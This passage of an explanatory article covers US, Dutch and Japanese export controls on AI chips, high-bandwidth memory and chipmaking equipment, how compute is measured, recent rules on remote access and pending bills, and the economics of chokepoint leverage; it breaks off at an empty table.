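# Export bans on AI chips and chipmaking equipment: their effect on AI compute and on the world's technology

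## What are AI chips made of, and who controls the supply?

An export control is a rule that forbids selling or transferring a listed item abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the most advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, and has tightened its controls on the machines that make them. China is the main target. The Netherlands and Japan, home to several of the leading machine makers, have joined in part, and China has responded with its own controls on rare earths and other minerals. These controls can affect AI compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models.

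Chips are well suited to export bans because very few firms can make them. A handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan perform stages of production that nobody else can yet do as well. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, meaning that it has so few suppliers that they can deny others access.

### The parts of an AI chip

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and running it mostly means multiplying grids of numbers. A graphics processor, or GPU, suits this work far better than an ordinary processor because it does thousands of simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions very fast. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, trace how the US designer Nvidia rebuilt its GPUs around grid multiplication.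 In 2017 it added small circuits called "tensor cores". The first version multiplied two four-by-four grids and added a third, doing 64 multiply-and-add steps per tick of the chip's clock.

These circuits sit on the logic die, a rectangle of silicon that does the chip's computing. A die can cover at most about 850 square millimetres, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Designers who want more computing power in one device therefore place several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, introduced in 2024, joins two large dies.

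The logic die has little room for data, so the weights sit next to it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory makers build HBM by stacking thin memory dies and running vertical wires through the stack. Its capacity determines how large a model one chip can hold, and its bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and logic, determines how long the arithmetic circuits sit idle. The logic die and the HBM rest on an interposer, usually a plain slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which provides thousands of short connections that would not fit on a circuit board. The package encloses the assembly and connects it to the outside.

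The part that limits the chip depends on the job. Training processes large batches of text together, so the chip uses each weight it reads from memory in many calculations, and arithmetic speed matters most, along with the links between chips. Running a finished model, or inference, has two phases. In "prefill", the chip processes the user's whole prompt in parallel, which also requires a lot of arithmetic. In "decode", it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to read the weights from memory again for each token.

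A rough calculation shows how much memory speed can limit a chip's output. The memory in Nvidia's H100, its flagship of 2022, delivers about 3.35 terabytes per second. If a model's weights fill 70 gigabytes, reading them once per token takes about 21 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens per second however fast the logic die is. The later H200, which the think tank IFP describes as essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100, moves about 4.8 terabytes per second and raises the limit to about 69. Operators partly compensate by serving many users with each pass through the weights, but every user's conversation also takes up memory.

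The imbalance has been getting worse. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at 16-bit precision doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Designers have responded by buying more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 on the H200, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Memory is now the most expensive part of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that it made up 63% of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024, while packaging made up 15% and logic dies 13%.

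### From design to data centre

A chip begins as a set of requirements, which engineers turn into a model of the circuit's logic and then into a physical blueprint. They use electronic design automation software, a field led by the US firms Synopsys and Cadence. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, and designers such as Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people. Engineers tailor each design to one manufacturing process, using data from the factory, so they cannot simply send the same files to a rival factory if the first one turns them away.

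Most designers own no factories. They send their files to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and in AI that almost always means Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The foundry starts with a polished silicon wafer 300 millimetres across and builds up the circuit in layers. For each layer it

- deposits a film of material and coats it with a light-sensitive chemical;
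- shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, a kind of stencil that holds the pattern for that layer;
- develops the coating, as in film photography, which leaves gaps where the pattern should go;
- etches away the material under the gaps and washes off the rest of the coating.

Between these rounds, the foundry implants other elements to change how the silicon conducts and polishes the surface flat. It builds the transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) first, then adds many layers of metal wiring above them. The whole process takes hundreds of steps. The lithography machines come mainly from ASML in the Netherlands. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the equipment for depositing and etching, and the US firm KLA leads in inspection equipment.

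Inspection matters because a single speck can ruin a die. In the simplest model, defects fall at random over the wafer, and the yield, or share of good dies, is *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. With one defect per ten square centimetres, about 67% of dies measuring four square centimetres are good, compared with about 45% of dies twice that size. AI chips use some of the largest dies in the industry, so an immature factory, which has more defects, loses an especially large share of them.

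Dies that pass testing go to packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the HBM and ship it to TSMC. TSMC mounts it beside the logic die on an interposer, a process it calls CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Other firms then fit the packages onto boards, the boards into servers and the servers into racks. A data centre has to supply each chip with about 1,000 watts, plus cooling and a fast network.

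The supply of HBM and CoWoS packaging limited AI chip production in 2025 more than the supply of logic dies did, even though the logic die is the most intricate part. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. TSMC made phone and computer chips on the same lines as AI logic dies and could in principle shift some of that capacity to AI. HBM and CoWoS had hardly any other customers whose share could be shifted.

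### Process nodes and the two kinds of light

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name such as "7 nm" or "3 nm". These names once referred to a real dimension on the chip but are now closer to brand names, so transistor density is the better comparison. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin generation, fits roughly 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI; the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry, fits 113 million. Higher density puts more arithmetic units on a die of the same size, and smaller transistors generally use less energy for each operation.

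Density depends above all on lithography. The finest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a machine can print in one exposure is

half-pitch = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and *k* reflects the quality of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and, with water between lens and wafer, reach an aperture of 1.35. That gives a floor of about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and with the 0.33 aperture of ASML's standard machines the floor drops to about 10. The wavelength is fourteen times shorter but the lines are only three and a half times finer, because EUV optics gather a narrower cone of light. Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the machine has to work in a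 vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. Only ASML has managed to build one for sale.

DUV can print features smaller than its single-exposure limit through multipatterning, in which the foundry splits one dense layer into several sparser patterns and prints them one after another so that the lines interleave. Each extra pass needs more processing and has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. Epoch AI notes that this slows production, raises costs and adds risk. As a foundry without EUV tries to print denser chips, its costs rise steeply and its yields fall, but there is no single node at which DUV stops working.

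### Who holds each stage

Few market share figures measure AI chips alone. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) ranks foundries by revenue from chips of every kind, so its figure for TSMC understates the company's share of AI chip production. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that nearly every AI chip in the world passes through TSMC's plants, most of which are in Taiwan. TrendForce ranks SMIC just behind Samsung, but it attributes SMIC's recent growth largely to PCs, notebooks and supporting chips for servers, so SMIC's revenue is a poor guide to how many AI processors it can make. For memory, EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives estimates for HBM specifically.

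| Stage | Leading firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia (US); then Google, Amazon and AMD (US), Huawei (China) | Nvidia: about half of units sold and over 66% of AI compute, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of all foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026; Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% (TrendForce) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, second quarter of 2026, with rounding (EconoTimes) |
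| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| DUV lithography | ASML; Nikon and Canon (Japan) | ASML leads |
| Deposition, etching, inspection | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Divided by type of tool |

The order of firms within a row can change quickly. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter of 2026, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. This hardly matters for export controls, since both firms are South Korean; the number of countries in the chain matters more. The United States leads in design, design software and many of the tools, but it has no domestic substitute for ASML and depends on Taiwan for most fabrication and on South Korea for most HBM. To close off the whole chain, it needs either the cooperation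 of the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments or rules that reach foreign companies through the US technology they use.

### Counting compute

A chip from 2026 may do several times the work of one from 2022, so comparing two countries' AI compute requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

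US regulators use a similar measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is about 15,800 either way. The two measures usually agree because halving the bits tends to double the speed. Nvidia's B300 is an exception because its designers favoured 4-bit arithmetic. It is worth about 3.4 H100s by TPP but only about 2.3 by its 8-bit speed. Estimates that use different measures can therefore disagree even when they start from the same number of chips.

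Both measures describe a chip's theoretical performance, and neither includes memory. An H200 therefore counts as exactly one H100e even though it can produce text considerably faster. The omission matters when measuring growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

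H100e totals also leave out networking. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which sit idle while they wait for one another's results. In Nvidia's current 72-chip racks, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to others in the rack but only about 100 to chips outside it, so speed depends heavily on how engineers divide up the work. Software can make an even bigger difference. According to Epoch AI, the choice of program for running a model can change the speed more than tenfold on identical hardware. Nvidia's software is far more mature than Huawei's. H100e totals are good enough to establish a tenfold gap in hardware between two countries, but a gap of 20 or 30% could easily disappear once memory and software are included.

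### Chips, machines and remote access

A government can withhold three different things, though debates about "chip bans" often treat them as one. The most obvious is the finished chip. A ban on chip sales takes effect quickly because the buyer can no longer expand its data centres with the best hardware, but the chips it already owns keep working. Those chips lose their value slowly. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model that developers trained on it.

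Withholding chipmaking equipment is meant to stop the target country from replacing imported chips with its own, so it works on a longer timescale than withholding chips and doesn't affect this year's imports. Machines are also easier to police than chips. An EUV machine weighs about 165 tons and needs its maker's engineers and spare parts to keep running, so it is very hard to transfer secretly. HBM and design software fall somewhere in between, since a country needs them to produce its own chips but they are neither finished chips nor factory machines.

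Remote use is the hardest to fit into export controls, which were designed for goods. A Chinese company can rent chips in a data centre in another country and train a model on them over the internet without any chip crossing the Chinese border. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) listed this "third-party computing" among the parts of the supply chain still open to China in September 2025. Renting provides the same computing power as owning the chips, but access is much less secure because the data centre's owner, or the owner's government, can end the arrangement at any time and keep the chips.

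## What do the export rules forbid?

The United States restricts chips, chipmaking equipment and remote use through one body of law, the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act exempts the Bureau from the usual duty to publish a draft and wait for comments, so several of the rules described here took effect the day they were published. The Netherlands and Japan have their own rules, mainly on equipment.

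### Licences, lists and foreign-made goods

Most of these rules require a licence for certain goods, destinations, buyers or uses rather than forbidding sales outright. Officials judge the applications according to a review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the exporter gives them a strong reason to agree. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application without that presumption. The presumption of denial worked as a ban on selling top AI chips to China, and the Bureau could later relax it without removing any chips from its list.

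The most important destinations in the chip rules are Macau and "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The same rules apply to companies from all these places, but only China has a large AI industry.

Other controls depend on who the buyer is. Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to foreign organisations on the Entity List, to which the Bureau added Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. But a listed company can buy through a subsidiary that isn't on the list. In September 2025 the Bureau responded with the Affiliates Rule. It extended the licence requirement to any firm in which listed parties hold 50% or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* (2025). The rule would cover, for example, a firm in which two listed companies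 held 30% and 25%. After six weeks the Bureau suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 in exchange for Chinese concessions on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. If a Taiwanese foundry uses US software or machines to make a controlled chip for a Chinese customer, the chip falls under US rules even if no American company handles it. Every advanced foundry uses tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, so the rule reaches practically every advanced chip. The Bureau used it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips and extended it to AI chips for China in 2022. TSMC has good reason to comply, because it could not keep its factories running for long without American tools and spare parts.

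US rules can also cover foreign goods that contain US components. Goods bound for China are usually covered if those components make up more than 25% of their value, but the Bureau can lower that threshold to zero for particular goods.

### The chip thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The first AI chip rule, of 7 October 2022, required an export licence for chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing speed and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition was meant to single out chips that work well in large clusters, but it also made the rule easy for Nvidia to avoid. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes per second, kept their processing speed the same, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

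The Bureau rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test and kept the threshold of 4,800 for what it now calls total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second times bit length. A chip's TPP is its highest score at any bit length, excluding the higher speeds that makers advertise for "sparse" grids, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The H100 scores about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or about 2,400.

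If the rule had limited only TPP, a designer could also have avoided it by splitting an H100 into four smaller chips, each scoring about 3,960, and letting the customer wire them together. The 2023 rule therefore added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. Each smaller chip would have a quarter of the TPP on a quarter of the area, so its density would be the same. A chip now needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.

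A second tier covers somewhat weaker chips, which exporters may send to China if they notify the Bureau first and it doesn't object. This tier begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 narrowly misses both thresholds, because its TPP of 2,368 is below 2,400 and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2. Nvidia made it by disabling most of the arithmetic capacity on the H100's full-size die, so much of the silicon that Chinese customers pay for is unused.

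| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Licence for China under 2022 rule | Licence for China under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The 2023 rule also covered more countries. A trade-law summary, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, lists a presumption of denial for all 22 countries under a US arms embargo and for Macau, new checks to help foundries recognise suspect designs, and a notification requirement for a few high-end gaming chips. The rule's most important change was a licence requirement for any company that is headquartered in one of those places or whose ultimate parent is. A Chinese firm could no longer avoid the rule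 by having its Singapore subsidiary take delivery. Later changes to the regulations left some doubt about whether this requirement still applied. The legal bulletin *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did.

Neither TPP nor density takes account of memory. The H20, for example, has under a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads its memory faster, at about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35, so it can generate text for a single user at least as quickly. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 would now need a licence. The Bureau can impose a requirement on one company this way without changing the published rule. By July the government had told Nvidia that it would grant the licences.

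### Equipment and memory

The October 2022 rule controlled machines largely according to the factory they were going to. It required a licence for equipment bound for Chinese plants that made

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those nodes;
- DRAM (ordinary working memory) with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
- flash storage chips with 128 or more layers.

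Toolmakers could therefore sell the same etching machine without a licence to a Chinese factory making older chips. This makes the control narrower and costs American toolmakers less revenue, but it works only if the seller knows what the buyer will make and the buyer doesn't later switch to advanced chips. The rule also barred US citizens, residents and companies from helping the advanced plants without a licence, and American engineers servicing machines in China had to stop work.

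The United States makes no lithography machines of this class, so the policy depended on Dutch and Japanese controls. The Dutch government had withheld a licence for EUV machines since 2019, and ASML has never delivered one to China. From September 2023 it also required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. The United States then used its own rules to restrict sales of two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, to some Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for those models, and in April 2025 it added certain measuring and inspection tools. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The Japanese rule doesn't name China, but exporters need approval for each sale there.

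The Japanese and Dutch lists focus on particular machines, so they block less than the American rules, which also restrict sales to certain factories and work by American personnel. A Japanese company can sell an unlisted tool to a Chinese factory that an American competitor may not supply. ASML's engineers can also keep servicing machines that China bought before the restrictions, as long as the Dutch government allows it. American toolmakers have complained about this difference since the restrictions began.

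On 2 December 2024 the Bureau added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers. Two new foreign direct product rules extended the equipment controls to machines made outside the United States. The Bureau exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries from the main rule, on the understanding that their governments would run comparable controls. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia got no exemption.

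The same package restricted HBM with a memory bandwidth density, the bandwidth of a memory stack divided by its area, above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The Bureau noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this threshold. The control covers SK Hynix and Samsung as well as Micron through the foreign direct product rule, so it cut off the legal supply of the part that Chinese AI chip designers had the most difficulty getting at home. It applies to HBM sold separately. Memory already mounted beside a processor counts as part of that chip, so each H20 that Nvidia sold in China legally included HBM.

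### The AI Diffusion Rule

Rules aimed at China don't settle how to treat other countries, where chips can be resold. The Biden administration tried to address this a week before leaving office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the controls on AI chips and added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries remained shut out. Most other countries had a national quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with larger allowances for approved data-centre companies.

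Chip companies and several partner governments objected strongly. Companies were to begin complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The quotas never limited anyone, so estimates of the effects of export controls should not include them.

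A companion rule from the same week survived, and it requires foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip until someone shows that it isn't. A trusted packaging company can do this by confirming, for example, that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Without this presumption, a Chinese AI company could order its processors through an obscure intermediary, because foundries see a chip's design but not how it will eventually be used.

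### Case-by-case licences for the H200

For three years each major rule had tightened the one before it, but in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the rules for some chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for customers in China and Macau. Supporters and opponents disagree about whether such sales keep China dependent on American chips or just strengthen its AI industry.

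The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, qualifies comfortably. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies, and Nvidia's B300, at roughly 54,000, does not. The bandwidth limit covers part of a chip's performance that TPP does not measure. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, which keeps companies from designing new chips to fall just under the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20.

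Total shipments of the product to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it may send at most 300,000 to China and Macau. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order or take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. In 2025, though, HBM and packaging were scarcer than foundry capacity.

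Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must also confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the deal. It may test a sample that it chooses from a batch. The Chinese customer must screen its own users, describe its physical security and prevent unauthorised parties from renting the chips remotely. The applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Sales for military purposes or to military users remain banned.

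Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, and the Bureau can compare two shipment totals. The ban on military use is much harder to enforce, because a chip that trains a commercial model can later run a military simulation, and American officials can inspect a site in China only with the Chinese government's consent.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial for the same H200 that its parent in Beijing might obtain.

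The Bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year. A licence allows a shipment but does not oblige the buyer or Chinese customs to accept it. In late February 2026, six weeks into the rule, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers. The company had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let them in. The case-by-case policy was still in place in early December.

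### Data centres outside China

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips that the export rules barred them from buying. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export, a view it repeated in 2014. At the time, cloud computing mostly meant storage and web hosting, and no one rented ten thousand processors to train a model.

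The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), filed on 16 November and effective three days later, leaves most of the old opinion in place but controls the hardware according to its use. (The text uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order replaced the term.) Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know that it will supply a "significant volume" of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking about the data centre's customers.

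Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 760 H100s, or roughly 220 B300s, which fill about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. This is far below the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a leading model, so the control will apply to many firms that only run models for their customers.

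The rule counts chips at separate sites together if the operator links them to work as a single system. It also applies after the first sale. A data centre that bought its processors for European customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company needs a licence to do so. Operators that were already serving Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will review applications case by case, so some of this business may continue.

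There are two ways around the rule. The first is its exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos to show a user, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security. These systems run on much the same hardware as AI models, so enforcement will depend on what the operator can learn about a customer's work. The second is to stay below the threshold by dividing compute between sites. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers. A Chinese company could in principle rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. That would be adequate for answering users' questions but poor for training one large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly.

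The second part of the rule covers countries where the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will be sent on to China. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Shipments to companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports them, so a US cloud company can keep building in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The Commerce Department may add more countries, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties including import restrictions.

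The rule also narrows the ways foundries and packaging firms can clear a chip from an unapproved designer, depending on where the designer or its parent is headquartered. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to treat remote access in the same way as physical shipments. The alignment is still incomplete, since a Chinese company needs permission to buy a single H100 but not to rent 500 of them abroad.

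### Bills before Congress

The rules above are regulations, which the president's officials can tighten or loosen without Congress, as the H20 and H200 decisions showed. Congress has been trying to write some of them into law. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July on a move to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, contains versions of all three bills, but the House had not voted on it as of that day.

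The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. It would also ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The top Blackwell chips already face a presumption of denial, so the immediate effect on trade would be small, but the administration could no longer approve them on its own, as it did with the H200. The defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access itself, as Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

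The Chip Security Act is a bill aimed at chip smuggling. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. One candidate mechanism uses signal delay to check a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer.

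The bill doesn't require this method. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits at the customer's site would also satisfy the committee's text, and that the audits need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is based on the plain wording of the definition. The Commerce Department could address it by choosing a stricter mechanism when it writes the regulation.

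The MATCH Act has caused the most trouble abroad because it would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. McGuire described the version in the defence bill as softer than the original, but it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy. The Netherlands and Japan would in effect lose some of the freedom the Bureau left them in December 2024.

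The Dutch government argues that it should decide what Dutch companies may export, and its trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to lobby against the act in Washington on 9 and 10 December. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's net revenue, and that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, considered the proposal too broad and thought it might be delayed until the following year. The bill's text, released later the same day, still included the proposal.

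## Why would withholding chips give a country leverage?

Refusing to sell something hurts a buyer only if the buyer can't get it, or something nearly as good, from anyone else. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory of national power on this point in 1945. According to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), Hirschman argued that a country's dependence is determined by how well it could find substitutes if trade stopped, but he and nearly everyone after him measured the volume of trade instead. Volume can be a poor measure of dependence because a country might buy millions of tonnes of soybeans from one seller and replace them within a season, while a foundry that needs a few dozen EUV machines can't buy them from anyone else.

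### What makes a chokepoint

A product gives its seller leverage when it has few suppliers and poor substitutes, and when new suppliers are slow to enter. Otherwise, a buyer facing a ban could turn to a supplier that hasn't joined it, switch to a substitute, or wait the short time it takes to build new factories.

AI chips meet these conditions better than most goods, partly because they can be hard to replace even where similar hardware exists. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that switching can mean rewriting software and retraining engineers. It also lists inventories among the things that determine how strong a chokepoint is, since a buyer with two years of stock can ignore a one-year ban.

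*Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), traces these bottlenecks to companies' ordinary pursuit of efficiency, not to any plan to create weapons. That pursuit tends to produce global networks with a few heavily used hubs. New users join the hub that already has the most users, and the hub gains experience that its rivals lack. A challenger then has to offer something better and also persuade many users to move at once. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut off its opponents (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). The H200 licences allow some of both, because applicants have to tell the US government which Chinese companies will use the chips remotely.

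One of their two main cases is financial messaging, where most banks rely on SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative. The United States can shut a country's banks out of SWIFT only if its allies agree, much as it needs the Dutch government to keep ASML's machines out of China. Losing SWIFT hurts a bank within a day, while a chip ban takes much longer to hurt a data centre.

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) defines a government's power over a foreign company as the largest cost the company would bear rather than lose access to what that government controls. TSMC's decision to drop Huawei in 2020 fits this definition, since losing American tools would have cost it far more than losing one large customer. The United States used its hold on chipmaking equipment to gain control over fabrication in Taiwan.

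Power also rises steeply as a country approaches full control of a product. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger calculate how much the price of a group of imports goes up for the target when the coercing country withholds its share:

price after ÷ price before = (1 ÷ (1 − share))^(1 ÷ (elasticity − 1))

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch between products. If it is 2, a 1% rise in one product's relative price makes buyers use about 2% less of it relative to the alternatives. Withholding 85% of supply then raises the price 6.7-fold, and withholding 95% raises it 20-fold. So a rival supplier that takes a tenth of the market, reducing the withheld share from 95% to 85%, removes two thirds of the effect. With an elasticity of 6, the value the three economists use for goods in general, the increases are only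 1.5-fold and 1.8-fold, so even near-total control gives little power over a product that is easy to replace.

In estimates for 2019, China was the least exposed to an American cutoff of the 14 countries plotted, because a large economy makes so much of what it uses. But the estimates treat all goods and non-financial services as one category, so they can't show a narrow dependence on something like AI chips.

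### A worked example

Suppose a country produces AI services from two equally important inputs: advanced chips, and everything else, including engineers, electricity and data. A standard formula in economics, the constant elasticity of substitution function, gives its output as

output = (½ × chips^*r* + ½ × other^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/elasticity

Both inputs start at 1, so output is 1. An embargo cuts the chips to 0.1. If the elasticity is 0.5, *r* is −1 and output falls to 1 ÷ (5 + 0.5), or about 18% of its former level. If the elasticity is 2, *r* is 0.5 and output falls to (0.158 + 0.5)², or about 43%.

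| Elasticity | Output after losing 90% of chips | Other inputs needed to restore output |
|---|---|---|
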